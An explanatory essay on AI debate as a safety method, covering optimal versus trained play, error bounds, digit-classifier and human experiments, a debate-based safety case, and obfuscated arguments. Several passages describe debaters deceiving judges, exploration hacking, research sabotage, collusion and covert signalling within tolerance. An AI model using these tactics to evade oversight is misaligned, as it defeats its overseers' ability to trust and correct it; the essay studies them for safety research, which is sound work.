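# Optimal play in AI debate and what trained, limited debaters actually aim at

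## The debate game and the two verdicts it can give

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, proposed debate as a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems answer the same question and then argue in front of a human judge, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The winner gets a reward, and over many debates both systems become better at winning.

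The usual way to train a system on human preferences is to have people rate its answers directly. This works as long as the rater can tell a good answer from one that only looks good. Debate is meant for cases where the rater can't, because it gives each of two competing systems a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The standard comparison is with the board game Go. A novice cannot judge a champion program's move, but can watch two copies of the program finish the game and then count the score.

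Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on perfect play. They hypothesise that if both debaters argued as well as possible, the result would be honest information far beyond the judge's own abilities. No trained system argues that well, so training may lead to a different answer than perfect play would. Researchers disagree about how large that gap is and which of the two answers a designer should aim for.

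### The rules

In its simplest form a debate has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge looks over the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. Each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

The game is zero-sum because one debater's gain is the other's loss. Each debater chooses what to defend, unlike in a school debating contest, where a debater might be assigned the false side.

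After training, steps 3 to 5 are no longer used. A user asks a question and takes the opening answer, although the debaters could still simulate a debate privately to improve it. The purpose of the arguments is to shape that answer during training, and the user normally doesn't see them.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali", which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing to add, she resigns and Bali wins. She may not switch to Hawaii, since Bali was already enough to beat Alaska. The judge never hears about the beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. A debate follows one line through a large tree of possible arguments, and that line is good evidence about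 the rest of the tree only if both debaters chose their statements well.

The scheme depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They regard this as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings.

### Working backward through an argument

*Optimal play* means that each debater uses the best possible strategy against the best possible opponent, with no limit on computation. In a game of alternating moves, you find it by working backward from the last move. Suppose Alice defends Alaska, Bob defends Bali, and each makes one statement, with Alice going first. The table shows how likely an imaginary judge is to choose Bali if the debate stops at each point.

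| Alice's objection | Bali's chance after the objection | Bob's reply | Bali's chance after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passport will not arrive in time | 20% | Expedited service takes two weeks | 90% |
| The passport will not arrive in time | 20% | Bali has nicer beaches | 25% |
| Bali is too hot | 60% | You prefer heat to cold | 85% |
| Bali is too hot | 60% | Bali has nicer beaches | 65% |

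Bob speaks last and picks the reply that gives Bali the best chance of winning, which is 90% if Alice raises the passport objection and 85% if she complains about the heat. Alice foresees both replies, so she complains about the heat. Bali therefore wins 85% of the time under optimal play, and a debater who has worked this out opens with Bali.

A debater might look one statement ahead when the full calculation requires looking two ahead. When it chooses its opening answer, this debater sees only the second column. The passport objection seems to cut Bali's chance of winning to 20%, so the debater expects Alaska to win 80% of the time and opens with Alaska.

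The *ideal verdict* is the answer that wins under a given judge and given rules when both debaters play optimally. Here it is Bali. The *trained verdict* is either the answer that trained debaters give or the answer that wins when they debate each other, and these two can differ. The short-sighted debaters open with Alaska, but if one of them had to defend Bali, it would find the passport reply when its turn came, because the debate would then be only one statement from its end. Practice could teach such debaters to open with Bali.

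Practice doesn't help if neither debater knows that expedited service exists. Without that reply in the table, Bob's best response to the passport objection gives him a 25% chance of winning, so Alaska wins 75% of debates no matter how many they play.

The definition of the ideal verdict doesn't guarantee that the verdict is true, because it depends on the judge. If the judge's numbers in the last column were different, Alaska could be the ideal verdict too.

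When debaters speak simultaneously, simple backward reasoning is no longer enough, so Irving and colleagues use the term *Nash equilibrium* for a pair of strategies from which neither debater can gain by changing only its own. They also use the term because a model's limited capacity can make a game in which everything is visible behave like one with hidden information. All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give a player the same expected payoff, so a debate has a single value. Real training could at best reach an approximate equilibrium.

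The proposed way to reach optimal play is *self-play*, in which a model improves by playing against copies of itself. The opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so the difficulty rises as the learner improves. Self-play had already produced very strong programs for Go, chess and the video game Dota 2. But in OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that announced the paper, Amodei and Irving warned that they had no theoretical guarantee that debate would arrive at optimal play or correct statements.

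### What unlimited debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues use a theorem from the theory of computation to show how much a debate can add to a weak judge. In the theorem, a computer program $H$ stands in for the human. $H$ must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

Alone, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one debater may hand it a piece of evidence $x$ to check, it can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify once somebody has found them. With a second debater who may answer $x$ with any $y$, Alice wins if

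$$\exists x\, \forall y.\; H(q, x, y) = 1,$$

that is, if she has some statement that survives every reply to question $q$. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate of polynomially many steps solves it. The proof is short. Textbooks already show how to write any PSPACE problem as a formula with alternating quantifiers, and each quantifier becomes one debater's turn.

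PSPACE is a very large class that includes both perfect play in Go with a turn limit and the simulation of a physical process for an exponential number of steps. But the theorem assumes a limited judge who never makes mistakes and debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) call the assumption of unlimited debaters too strong.

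Counting prime numbers shows what that assumption hides. Suppose Alice states how many primes lie below some large number, then gives a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half in two, Bob points again, and they continue until a single number is left for the judge to test.

For example, suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She says four are below 8 and three are from 8 to 15. Bob challenges the upper half, which contains only two. Alice then says that one of her three is from 8 to 11 and two are from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the range from 12 to 15, where 13 is the only prime. Alice puts one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15, and Bob challenges the second pair. Alice must now claim that either 14 or 15 is prime. The judge checks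 the number she names, finds that it isn't prime, and rules against her.

For the primes below $2^{200}$, the same debate takes 200 halvings. The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number for primality. Bob has no winning reply to a true total, so the ideal verdict is the exact count, which has 59 digits.

The ideal verdict on this question exists, but no real debater can find it with known methods. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite, which Lagarias and Odlyzko published in 1987, needs a number of steps close to the square root of the range, here about $2^{100}$, or $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. A machine that took a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years. *Computing $\pi(N)$* (Hirsch, Kessler and Mendlovic, 2022) gives a more elementary method, but its running time also grows roughly as the square root of the range. For comparison, in 2022 David Baugh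 and Kim Walisch announced the exact count up to $10^{29}$, which is about $2^{96}$. Nobody has proved that a much faster method is impossible.

Trained debaters could get the leading digits from standard approximations but would have to guess the rest. Alice's total would almost certainly be false, and Bob, who cannot count either half himself, would have no sure way to tell where the error was. Irving and colleagues would like the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. But they recognize that debate is useless if pleading ignorance always wins, and that an observer would notice debaters who plead it too often but may not notice one who should have pleaded it and did not.

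### Three sources of error

A trained verdict can be false because the judge would err even under optimal play, because the debaters cannot find the best moves, or because training fails to find the best strategy the model could represent. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, a wiser judge would not help debaters who cannot count the primes below $2^{200}$, and a faster computer would not make a judge less prejudiced.

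In the prime-counting example, the only problem is that the debaters cannot find the best moves. A related problem is that a much stronger Alice may be able to lie in ways that Bob cannot refute. Self-play removes this inequality by using the same model for both sides, but equally matched debaters can still overlook the same reply, as in the example of the unknown passport service. Obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw is hard for either debater to find, depend on this same limitation.

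The game of Nim illustrates a failure of training. Players take turns removing counters from several heaps, and a short parity calculation on the heap sizes shows which move wins. Even a small neural network can represent a parity calculation. Yet in the experiments of *Impartial Games* (2022), a self-play program modelled on AlphaZero, the system that mastered Go and chess, had significant difficulty learning Nim, especially on larger boards. The researchers point to the noisy training signal that self-play provides, and the network's capacity was probably not the obstacle. Irving and colleagues describe a way debate training could fail. Both debaters learn to be honest and, because they no longer meet lies, forget how to expose them, so one goes back to lying and wins for a while.

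The judge's own errors are easiest to study when the debaters play almost perfectly, as in an experiment by Irving and colleagues. Their judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two debaters who saw the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit that it had to name in advance. A search, not a trained model, chose each move by running 10,000 trial continuations with full access to the judge, so the play was probably close to optimal. The judge was right on 59.4% of images when it saw six random pixels. With debate, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images and the dishonest debater won on the other 11.1%. Successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, which Irving and colleagues attribute to the rule that debaters could reveal only inked pixels. Under that rule, the honest debater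 could not show a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

Human judges tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, suggest that debate may improve judges above some threshold of ability and make those below it worse. They offer this only as an intuition. If they are right, a weak judge would do worse with better debaters, because the optimal strategy would be to exploit the judge's weakness.

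### Perfect debaters with too little time

Even a careful and unprejudiced judge can reach a false verdict when the debate is short. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, prove this in a simple model. The world is a long list of facts, each a number between 0 and 1, and the question asks for a quantity that depends on some of them. Both debaters know every fact. Each gives an answer and then reveals $N$ facts, one at a time. The judge can verify each revealed fact, so debaters gain nothing by lying about one. The judge starts with the correct probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule, and rewards the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate. The judge is naive only in treating the revealed facts as if nobody had chosen them to persuade.

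If the answer depends on at most $N$ facts, optimal debaters give the true answer, because either of them could reveal all the relevant facts alone, so neither can gain from a false answer. If it depends on $N+1$ facts, the error, on a scale from 0 to 1, can be 1 in the worst case and ½ on average.

The average case comes from a parity question. There are four relevant facts, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the question is whether the number of ones is odd. Each debater gets three statements, so together they could state all four facts. But if one debater wants the judge to stay uncertain, it can spend its three statements on irrelevant matters, and the other can then reveal only three of the facts. As long as one fact is missing, the judge's estimate stays at ½. The only optimal answer is therefore ½, which is wrong by ½ in every possible world.

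Kovařík and Carey's worst case is a claim that is true only if all $N+1$ facts have the value exactly 1. An honest debater can show only $N of them. The judge knows that the last fact was equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, so the judge assigns zero probability to it being exactly 1 and rejects the claim with full confidence, even when it is true.

Short debates can also favour a side with one striking argument over a side with many modest ones. Kovařík and Carey analyse questions on which each fact is independent evidence. Evidence then adds up on the log-odds scale, where 0 means even chances and positive numbers favour the claim, and each optimal debater presents its strongest items first. Suppose the judge starts at 0, one fact worth 3 supports the claim, and ten facts worth 1 each oppose it. All eleven facts together put the claim at −7, a probability below one in a thousand.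 With one statement per side, the judge hears 3 for and 1 against and ends at +2, or 88%, so both optimal debaters would give 88% as their opening answer. The judge leans against the claim only if each side can make at least four statements.

Stalling works on other questions in the model. A debater raises an unlikely problem, the judge's estimate drops sharply, and the opponent must use one or more statements to offer an equally unlikely fix. For some questions, no single answer is optimal because the result depends on who speaks last, and every answer between the two possible final estimates does equally well. A large advantage for the last speaker is therefore a useful warning sign, which an experimenter could measure by reversing the speaking order.

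These debaters may reveal only single facts, which severely limits them. The prime-counting debate covers $2^{200}$ numbers in 200 halvings because Alice must commit to claims about whole ranges, and Bob can follow a false claim down to a single number that the judge can check. Kovařík and Carey describe such high-level claims as an especially promising extension of their model.

Claims of that kind can leave the judge very little to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question's input and the debate together, to decide correctly. Their main tool is cross-examination. Alice writes down the result of every elementary logical operation in a long computation, and Bob points to one result that does not follow. The judge reads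 Bob's pointer, the result at that place and its two inputs, which is at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits for a computation of $s$ operations. If the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the question's input, the judge must read at least $\log_2 n$ bits. They also prove that the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to $\log n$ are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slight enlargement of PSPACE that allows the judge a moderate amount of fixed advice for each input length.

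Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, regardless of how complex the problem is. That is a little low, because 20 is the minimum for an input of that size. For a computation of a trillion operations, the upper bound is 43, which is still very few bits to read. For harder problems, the theorem gives only the rate at which the number of queries grows.

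This shifts the work from the judge to the debaters. In that example, Alice writes out a trillion results and Bob has to find the false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume throughout that the debaters have unlimited computing power. They list as an open problem whether so few queries would still be enough for the judge if the debaters had computational limits.

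## The case that near-optimal debaters are nearly honest

Real debaters will always make some mistakes, so the case for debate has to cover play that is good but not perfect. The optimistic view is that such play is nearly honest. On this view, a near-optimal debater will sometimes overlook an argument, but it gains nothing by deceiving the judge, because an equally strong opponent would expose the deception. Irving and colleagues expressed this hope in 2018, and it depends on it being easier to refute a lie than to tell one.

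### Why a lie may be hard to defend

A liar has to invent details that are consistent with everything else the judge can check. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. The debaters can say anything, and each can reveal one pixel, which it cannot falsify. Alice truthfully says that the animal is a cat and marks a small rectangle with the cat's green eye at its centre. Bob, who has claimed that it is a dog, replies that the green is a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would also show at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each time Bob invents another detail, Alice can test it, until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel and Alice reveals it.

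Irving and colleagues played this game informally at OpenAI, and the honest player tended to win. They usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because making up a detailed lie is hard. They report no win rates. Both players could also see the truth immediately, unlike debaters who must work hard to find it.

The rules also help the honest side. A debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of its opponent's arguments, whereas a speaker in a debating contest loses credit for leaving any argument unanswered. Judges may find this unnatural. If Bob makes a moving point and a weak one, the judge may still believe the moving point after Alice shows that the weak one is misleading. Irving and colleagues therefore expect judges to need explicit instructions. When an argument combines many weak pieces of evidence, they suggest that debaters state their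 confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a piece only if the debater overstated that confidence.

If lying is harder, Irving and colleagues expect both debaters in every Nash equilibrium to tell the truth as convincingly as they can and to look for details that the other missed. The researchers also hope that these debaters would be about as capable as AI systems trained without any safety measures.

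### Keeping the opponents matched

None of this works if Bob is too weak to catch Alice. The first remedy is self-play, which gives both debaters the same network weights. One of them may still benefit from speaking first or last. The judge can correct for this by reading two debates with the order reversed and deciding who did better overall, but this doubles the amount the judge has to read.

Even equally strong debaters can hide information from each other. Irving and colleagues propose letting each debater read the other's activations from earlier turns. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. Bob can then detect when Alice defends an answer that her network represents as false. Training treats the activations as fixed inputs so that Alice does not learn to change them to confuse Bob. Irving and colleagues expect this to make deliberate lies trivial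 to discover, "if not to refute". Bob still has to convince a judge who cannot read activations. And if Alice's answer is wrong but her network does not represent it as false, Bob has no lie to discover.

A third remedy is to reward debaters for their score instead of only for winning. In Go, a player who is behind often starts a large, risky fight because a heavy defeat counts the same as a narrow one. A losing debater who is rewarded only for winning has the same reason to try a misleading claim. Suppose the judge scores a debate from −1 to 1, and Alice expects to finish at −0.2 if she stays honest. A misleading claim would give her a 25% chance of finishing at +0.4 and a 75% chance of finishing at −0.8. The claim would raise her chance of winning from 0 to 25% but lower her expected score from −0.2 to −0.5, so she would benefit from it only if she were rewarded for winning and not for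 her score.

Graded scores discourage only gambles that make the average result worse. They also require more information from the judge, and Irving and colleagues say it is unclear how to ask people for such scores.

In section 5.5 of their paper, Irving and colleagues accept that no practical system can play optimally, so what matters is how debaters behave near the optimum. They hope that both debaters would try to be honest there, "sometimes missing arguments but not intentionally misleading the human", but they call this hope "far from a solid argument". They distinguish the question of whether near-optimal play is truthful from the question of whether training can find such play. Whether near-optimal play is truthful depends heavily on the judge, especially on how much the judge values a better argument compared with an exposed flaw.

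### When the hope holds

Irving and colleagues suggest that theorists could define approximately optimal play by adding randomness to their models, but they give no bound on the errors of such play. A simple bound follows from the definition of an approximate equilibrium.

Suppose Alice answers each question and Bob tries to refute her answer in front of the judge. Bob wins if he succeeds, and Alice wins otherwise. The bound depends on three numbers.

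- $a$ is the risk of honesty. Alice has an honest strategy available, and whatever Bob does, her true answers lose with probability at most $a$.
- $b$ is the refutation probability. Bob has a strategy available that defeats Alice's false answers with probability at least $b$.
- $\varepsilon$ is the distance from equilibrium. Neither debater can raise its probability of winning by more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy alone.

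Let $f$ be the share of questions that Alice currently answers falsely, and let $L$ be the probability that she loses, averaged over all questions.

1. If Bob switched to his refuting strategy, he would win at least a share $b$ of the debates about false answers. That is at least $fb$ of all debates, even if he lost every debate about a true answer. He now wins with probability $L$ and can gain at most $\varepsilon$, so $L \ge fb - \varepsilon$.
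2. If Alice switched to her honest strategy, she would lose with probability at most $a$. She too can gain at most $\varepsilon$, so $L \le a + \varepsilon$.
3. Together these give $fb - \varepsilon \le a + \varepsilon$, and therefore

$$f \le \frac{a + 2\varepsilon}{b}.$$

The third step uses the zero-sum rule because $L$ has to be both Alice's losses and Bob's wins. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, which would break that rule. They rejected this because nobody can define honesty in advance, and the debaters could collude on lies that sound consistent.

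| Risk of honesty, $a$ | Refutation probability, $b$ | Distance from equilibrium, $\varepsilon$ | Largest possible share of false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 4% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 20% |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 100% (no bound) |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 14% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 | 10% |

The third row describes a possible outcome as well as a weakness of the method. Suppose Alice always lies and Bob catches her 1% of the time. Bob could gain one percentage point by switching to his best strategy, which would catch her 2% of the time. Alice could also gain one point by becoming honest, since she would then never lose. Neither can gain more than that, so they are at an approximate equilibrium in which every answer is false.

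The hope therefore holds when honesty is safe and $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $b$, not just small in absolute terms. Obfuscated arguments are one reason $b$ might be tiny.

Complexity theorists met a similar problem in *rational proofs*, in which a weak verifier pays powerful provers for their answers. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) notes that a prover who loses little by lying may return a default answer without computing anything. The paper calls the payment lost by misreporting the *utility gap*. It distinguishes gaps that, as the question's length $n$ grows, stay above a constant, shrink like $1/n^k$ for some fixed $k$, or shrink exponentially. The difference matters for debate too, because if $b$ were $1/n^2$, then at $n = 100$ it would be 0.0001, and a 4% limit on false answers would require an $\varepsilon$ of two in a million, even with $a = 0$.

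*Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) shows that the reward lost by lying grows in proportion to the payment, so the size of this gap means little unless the total budget is fixed. The bound avoids this problem by measuring both $b$ and $\varepsilon$ in probability of winning. A larger prize for each win therefore changes neither number unless it also makes training more precise.

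The risk of honesty can also be large. It is close to 1 for the exact count of primes below $2^{200}$, because Alice cannot find the true answer. It can be large even when both debaters know everything. In the short debates that Kovařík and Carey analyse, an honest debater with one statement too few always loses on some questions. On those questions $a$ is 1, and better training does not help.

Some debates in their model never settle. The question is again whether an odd number of the relevant facts have the value 1, but the judge now expects almost every fact to be 0, when all of them are actually 1. After each revealed 1, the judge is confident that no more are coming and reverses the verdict. If there are enough relevant facts, whoever speaks last can choose the outcome by revealing another 1 or something irrelevant. With a random speaking order, a true answer then loses about half the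 time. Irving and colleagues point out that designers can detect this problem by asking the judge for an opinion after each statement and checking whether it still swings at the end.

The bound changes only slightly when both debaters state an answer, as in the original game. Suppose the speaking order is random, so that two copies of the same strategy each win half the time, and that an honest strategy wins at least half its debates against true answers and at least $\tfrac12 + \delta$ of its debates against false ones. If Bob answers falsely on a share $f$ of questions, an honest Alice would win at least $\tfrac12 + \delta f$ of her debates. At an approximate equilibrium she wins at most $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$, since Bob could otherwise gain more than $\varepsilon$ by copying her. She can gain at most another $\varepsilon$ by becoming honest, so $f \le 2\varepsilon/\delta$, with the margin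 $\delta$ taking the place of $b$.

These numbers are all averages over questions, so the errors can be concentrated in one kind of question. If that kind makes up a share $q$ of the total, a debater who changes strategy only on those questions can still gain at most $\varepsilon$ overall, which allows an average gain of up to $\varepsilon/q$ on them. The bound for that kind then becomes $(a + 2\varepsilon/q)/b$. With $a = 0$, $b = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, up to 40% of answers can be false on a kind that makes up 10% of the questions, and all of them can be false on a kind that makes up 4%.

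### What the digit experiment measured

The experiment with handwritten digits is early evidence about $a$. Debate raised accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

For each image, Irving and colleagues used a search to choose the pixels, played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded. Because the search is partly random, the liar could win one of the nine games by luck. They reduced this effect by averaging three games for each lie. Without the averaging, the honest debater won on 87.7% of images with six pixels, only about one percentage point lower than with it.

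The requirement to name the lie in advance mattered much more. Without it, the liar could change the story as the evidence came in and win with any wrong guess by the judge, and the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

In the games with a named lie and six pixels, the liar won on 11.1% of images. This gives a rough estimate of $a$, because a true answer lost although both sides played well. These wins reflect weaknesses in the judge and the rules more than in the debaters. The judge was a small neural network trained on randomly chosen pixels, and it had never seen pixels chosen to mislead it. Passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 was particularly easy. A stronger liar would have found the judge's weaknesses at least as reliably, and the rules would still have stopped a stronger honest debater from showing the blank spots that disprove an 8.

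The LessWrong forum post *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* describes a later version of the experiment. It ruled out weak play as an explanation by having the debaters search the complete tree of moves against a judge with fixed weights. The judge sees four of an image's 36 cells, and the right four would have been enough. When a helper chose the cells that best supported the class a strong classifier assigned to the image, the judge recognised 99.2% of the digits, compared with 60.6% from random cells.

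Across six sets of images, debate in front of this fixed judge was never more than 2.9 percentage points better than simply averaging the judge's opinion over many random selections of cells. The post also tested a lone adviser who picks an answer and all the evidence for it. As this adviser got better at optimising against the judge, its accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 points, while debate's accuracy stayed about the same. The opponent in debate seems mainly to have prevented the adviser from exploiting the judge.

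Other judges in the post learned from evidence the players had selected. On digits, such a judge reached 92.3% accuracy in the best version of debate and 95.8% with a lone adviser and no opponent. In this toy setting, a matched opponent largely stopped helping once the judge had learned how the evidence was chosen. Human judges are harder to retrain than a small network, so an opponent who prevents exploitation may help them more.

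### From a hope to a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), all at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), outline one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. Their main worry is sabotage, such as a research paper with false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. The case depends on four claims.

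| Claim | Evidence it would need | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium | A proof that efficient debaters can play such an equilibrium; diminishing returns from training; assurance that the debaters have not avoided better strategies | Nobody knows how to get that assurance |
| At any such equilibrium, the agent errs on at most a share ε′ of cases | A proof that debate imitates a trusted but unaffordable process; trial debates that test human judges; tests of the model that simulates them | No evidence yet for stability |
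| The error rate does not drift far during deployment | Continued debate training on the agent's new work, with frequent enough updates | Fails where a few errors could do great harm |
| The setting can tolerate that many errors | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage requires; a calculation of how many the agent can take | Runs might coordinate in spite of the resets |

In the bound, the first claim is about $\varepsilon$, and the second requires a small $a$ and a large enough $b$. Buhl and colleagues define the equilibrium over whole policies and the expected reward of those policies, so their guarantee also holds on average over questions.

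One of their proposed tests of the first claim measures $\varepsilon$ almost directly. Developers would freeze Alice and continue to train Bob against her. If Bob's win rate rose by five percentage points, $\varepsilon$ would be at least 0.05. If it did not rise, either Bob had no better strategy or training had failed to find it. Buhl and colleagues worry most about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a well-rewarded strategy so that training will not reinforce it. For example, both debaters might keep quiet about a counterargument that they do not want people to know. Buhl and colleagues call their belief that this is the main way to miss the equilibrium "mostly a hunch".

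UK AISI also posted the sketch on a forum, where one commenter objected that this first claim contains most of the difficulty. A general guarantee against exploration hacking would let developers get an AI to reveal anything it knows that they can verify, which the commenter considers almost as hard as alignment itself. The commenter also expects further training to keep improving the debaters, so developers would never know when they were close enough to the optimum. The bound supports this second worry, because how close the debaters need to be depends on $b$, and a developer can only estimate $b$ from the refutations it finds.

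Another commenter doubted that two superhuman debaters would settle on honesty and expected a "manipulation tug-of-war". One author replied that debates which narrow to sub-claims should favour honesty, because a debater can lose on a single inconsistency and cannot hide it among other claims. The author was unsure whether this would work and wanted to see experiments.

For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues imagine a process, far too large to run in practice, that works through every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about each branch. A proof would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and separate evidence would have to show that those answers are mostly true. They might not be, even with careful judges. For example, a debater might define the same word differently in two branches, so that each looks valid on its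 own, and a judge who sees only the ends of branches would miss the inconsistency. Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, but shared biases would not. Researchers could measure those biases by running trial debates in mathematics and checking the results against known answers, though the measurements might not apply to questions whose answers are unknown.

Researchers are still working on the proof. The protocol Buhl and colleagues had in mind gives average-case guarantees, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) claims worst-case guarantees for a different protocol, under a stronger equilibrium concept. Worst-case guarantees could rule out a rare kind of question on which perfect debaters always fail, but trained debaters would still be only approximately optimal on average.

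Buhl and colleagues deal with concentrated errors in the fourth claim. They assume that every remaining error does as much damage as possible, as if a hostile agent had chosen where to err. An agent that takes 1,000 actions in a run with a 4% error rate makes 40 bad ones on average, so successful sabotage would have to require well over 40. They also give a version for gradual harm. Let $\rho$ be the most harm that one decision can do, $k$ the delay before retraining and $T$ the number of decisions. The total loss is then at most on the order of

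$$\rho k \sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T.$$

The first term per decision shrinks over time, but the second stays at $\rho\varepsilon'$. More training during deployment can correct for new conditions, but not for the errors that debate fails to catch.

An agent can also do harm without giving any false answers. Buhl and colleagues note that debates about whether a paper contains untrue claims might miss statements that are true but subtly misleading. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a related problem mathematically. Many arguments may win a debate, and a debater with a second goal can choose the ones that serve it.

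In their example, Alice works through a long computation, stating the probability that each successive bit is 1. Bob may challenge any of these numbers, but the judge rules against Alice only if the challenged number is wrong by more than a small margin. Within that margin, Alice can nudge her numbers up or down to send the judge information about an unrelated yes-or-no question. The information sent in each round is tiny and grows with the square of the nudge's size, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Alice can therefore reveal a substantial amount while the verdict stays correct and her chance of winning stays acceptable.

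This directly challenges the hope that near-optimal debaters miss arguments but do not mislead. However, Holland and colleagues prove only that the opportunity to mislead exists, and do not test whether trained debaters would use it. As a partial remedy, they let Bob check for small errors that persist across several rounds. This gives the judge more work and limits only the kind of signalling they study.

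## The case that limited debaters favour answers nobody can refute

The bound $(a + 2\varepsilon)/b$ limits false answers only if opponents can often defeat them. On a more pessimistic view of debate, there are false answers that opponents almost never defeat, because nobody in the debate can find the mistake. Researchers at OpenAI came to this view after having people play the debate game against each other.

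### Debates between people

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the experiments their team ran in the second half of 2019. People who understood physics stood in for capable AI systems, and people who knew little physics judged them. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

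The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles that require careful thought but little calculation. For example, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water. When it melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise? (It stays the same, because the floating cube displaces its own weight in water.)

At first the debaters wrote free text, and it was hard to make the dishonest ones commit to a clear position. One pretended not to understand an awkward question and replied with a different question. Others framed the problem misleadingly and then made claims that were individually true. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably pick the right answer.

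The team therefore tightened the rules. Each debater made two to four short claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with a single objection. The judge ruled only on the last, narrow disagreement. Dishonest debaters then began to exploit vague words. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with its air bubble, depending on which claim was under attack. So the team let debaters question a saved copy of their opponent that had not seen the later rounds and could not know which meaning would be convenient. Human debaters cannot be copied, so the team imitated this by replaying the debate from an earlier round.

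A later rule made debaters give up a few points to choose which claim to examine next. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can regain those points by winning, but a dishonest one who only wants to waste time loses them.

All these rules help an honest debater only if the debater knows which claim is wrong, not just that some claim must be.

### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts further from one of two pipes. As the honest debater, she believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise a perpetual motion machine would be possible. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that the pressure was higher in one pipe and so its water went further. In the honest role, she was fairly sure this was wrong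 but could not say which step failed. A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing, but would have had to weigh two whole arguments against each other, which debate is meant to make unnecessary.

Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*, a forum post from December 2020. An *obfuscated argument* has a few false steps and is too large to search. Neither debater knows where the false steps are, though both may know that the conclusion is wrong.

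Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has published the primes. Bob truthfully says the number has prime factors smaller than itself. He supports this with a quick test that detects numbers with such factors and a proof that the test works. Alice says it has none, because there is no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of her two claims is false, but if he could reliably tell which one to attack, he could factor RSA-2048. He can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and Alice can say the same about his proof.

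Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work in a real debate, because Bob could probably persuade the judge that a mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than the factors of a huge number. They worry more about ordinary subjects, where Alice can follow a general recipe.

1. She starts with an answer that she has to defend, which may be false.
2. She picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about even odds if her answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say.
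3. She argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies her answer.
4. She defends each of these statements in the same way.

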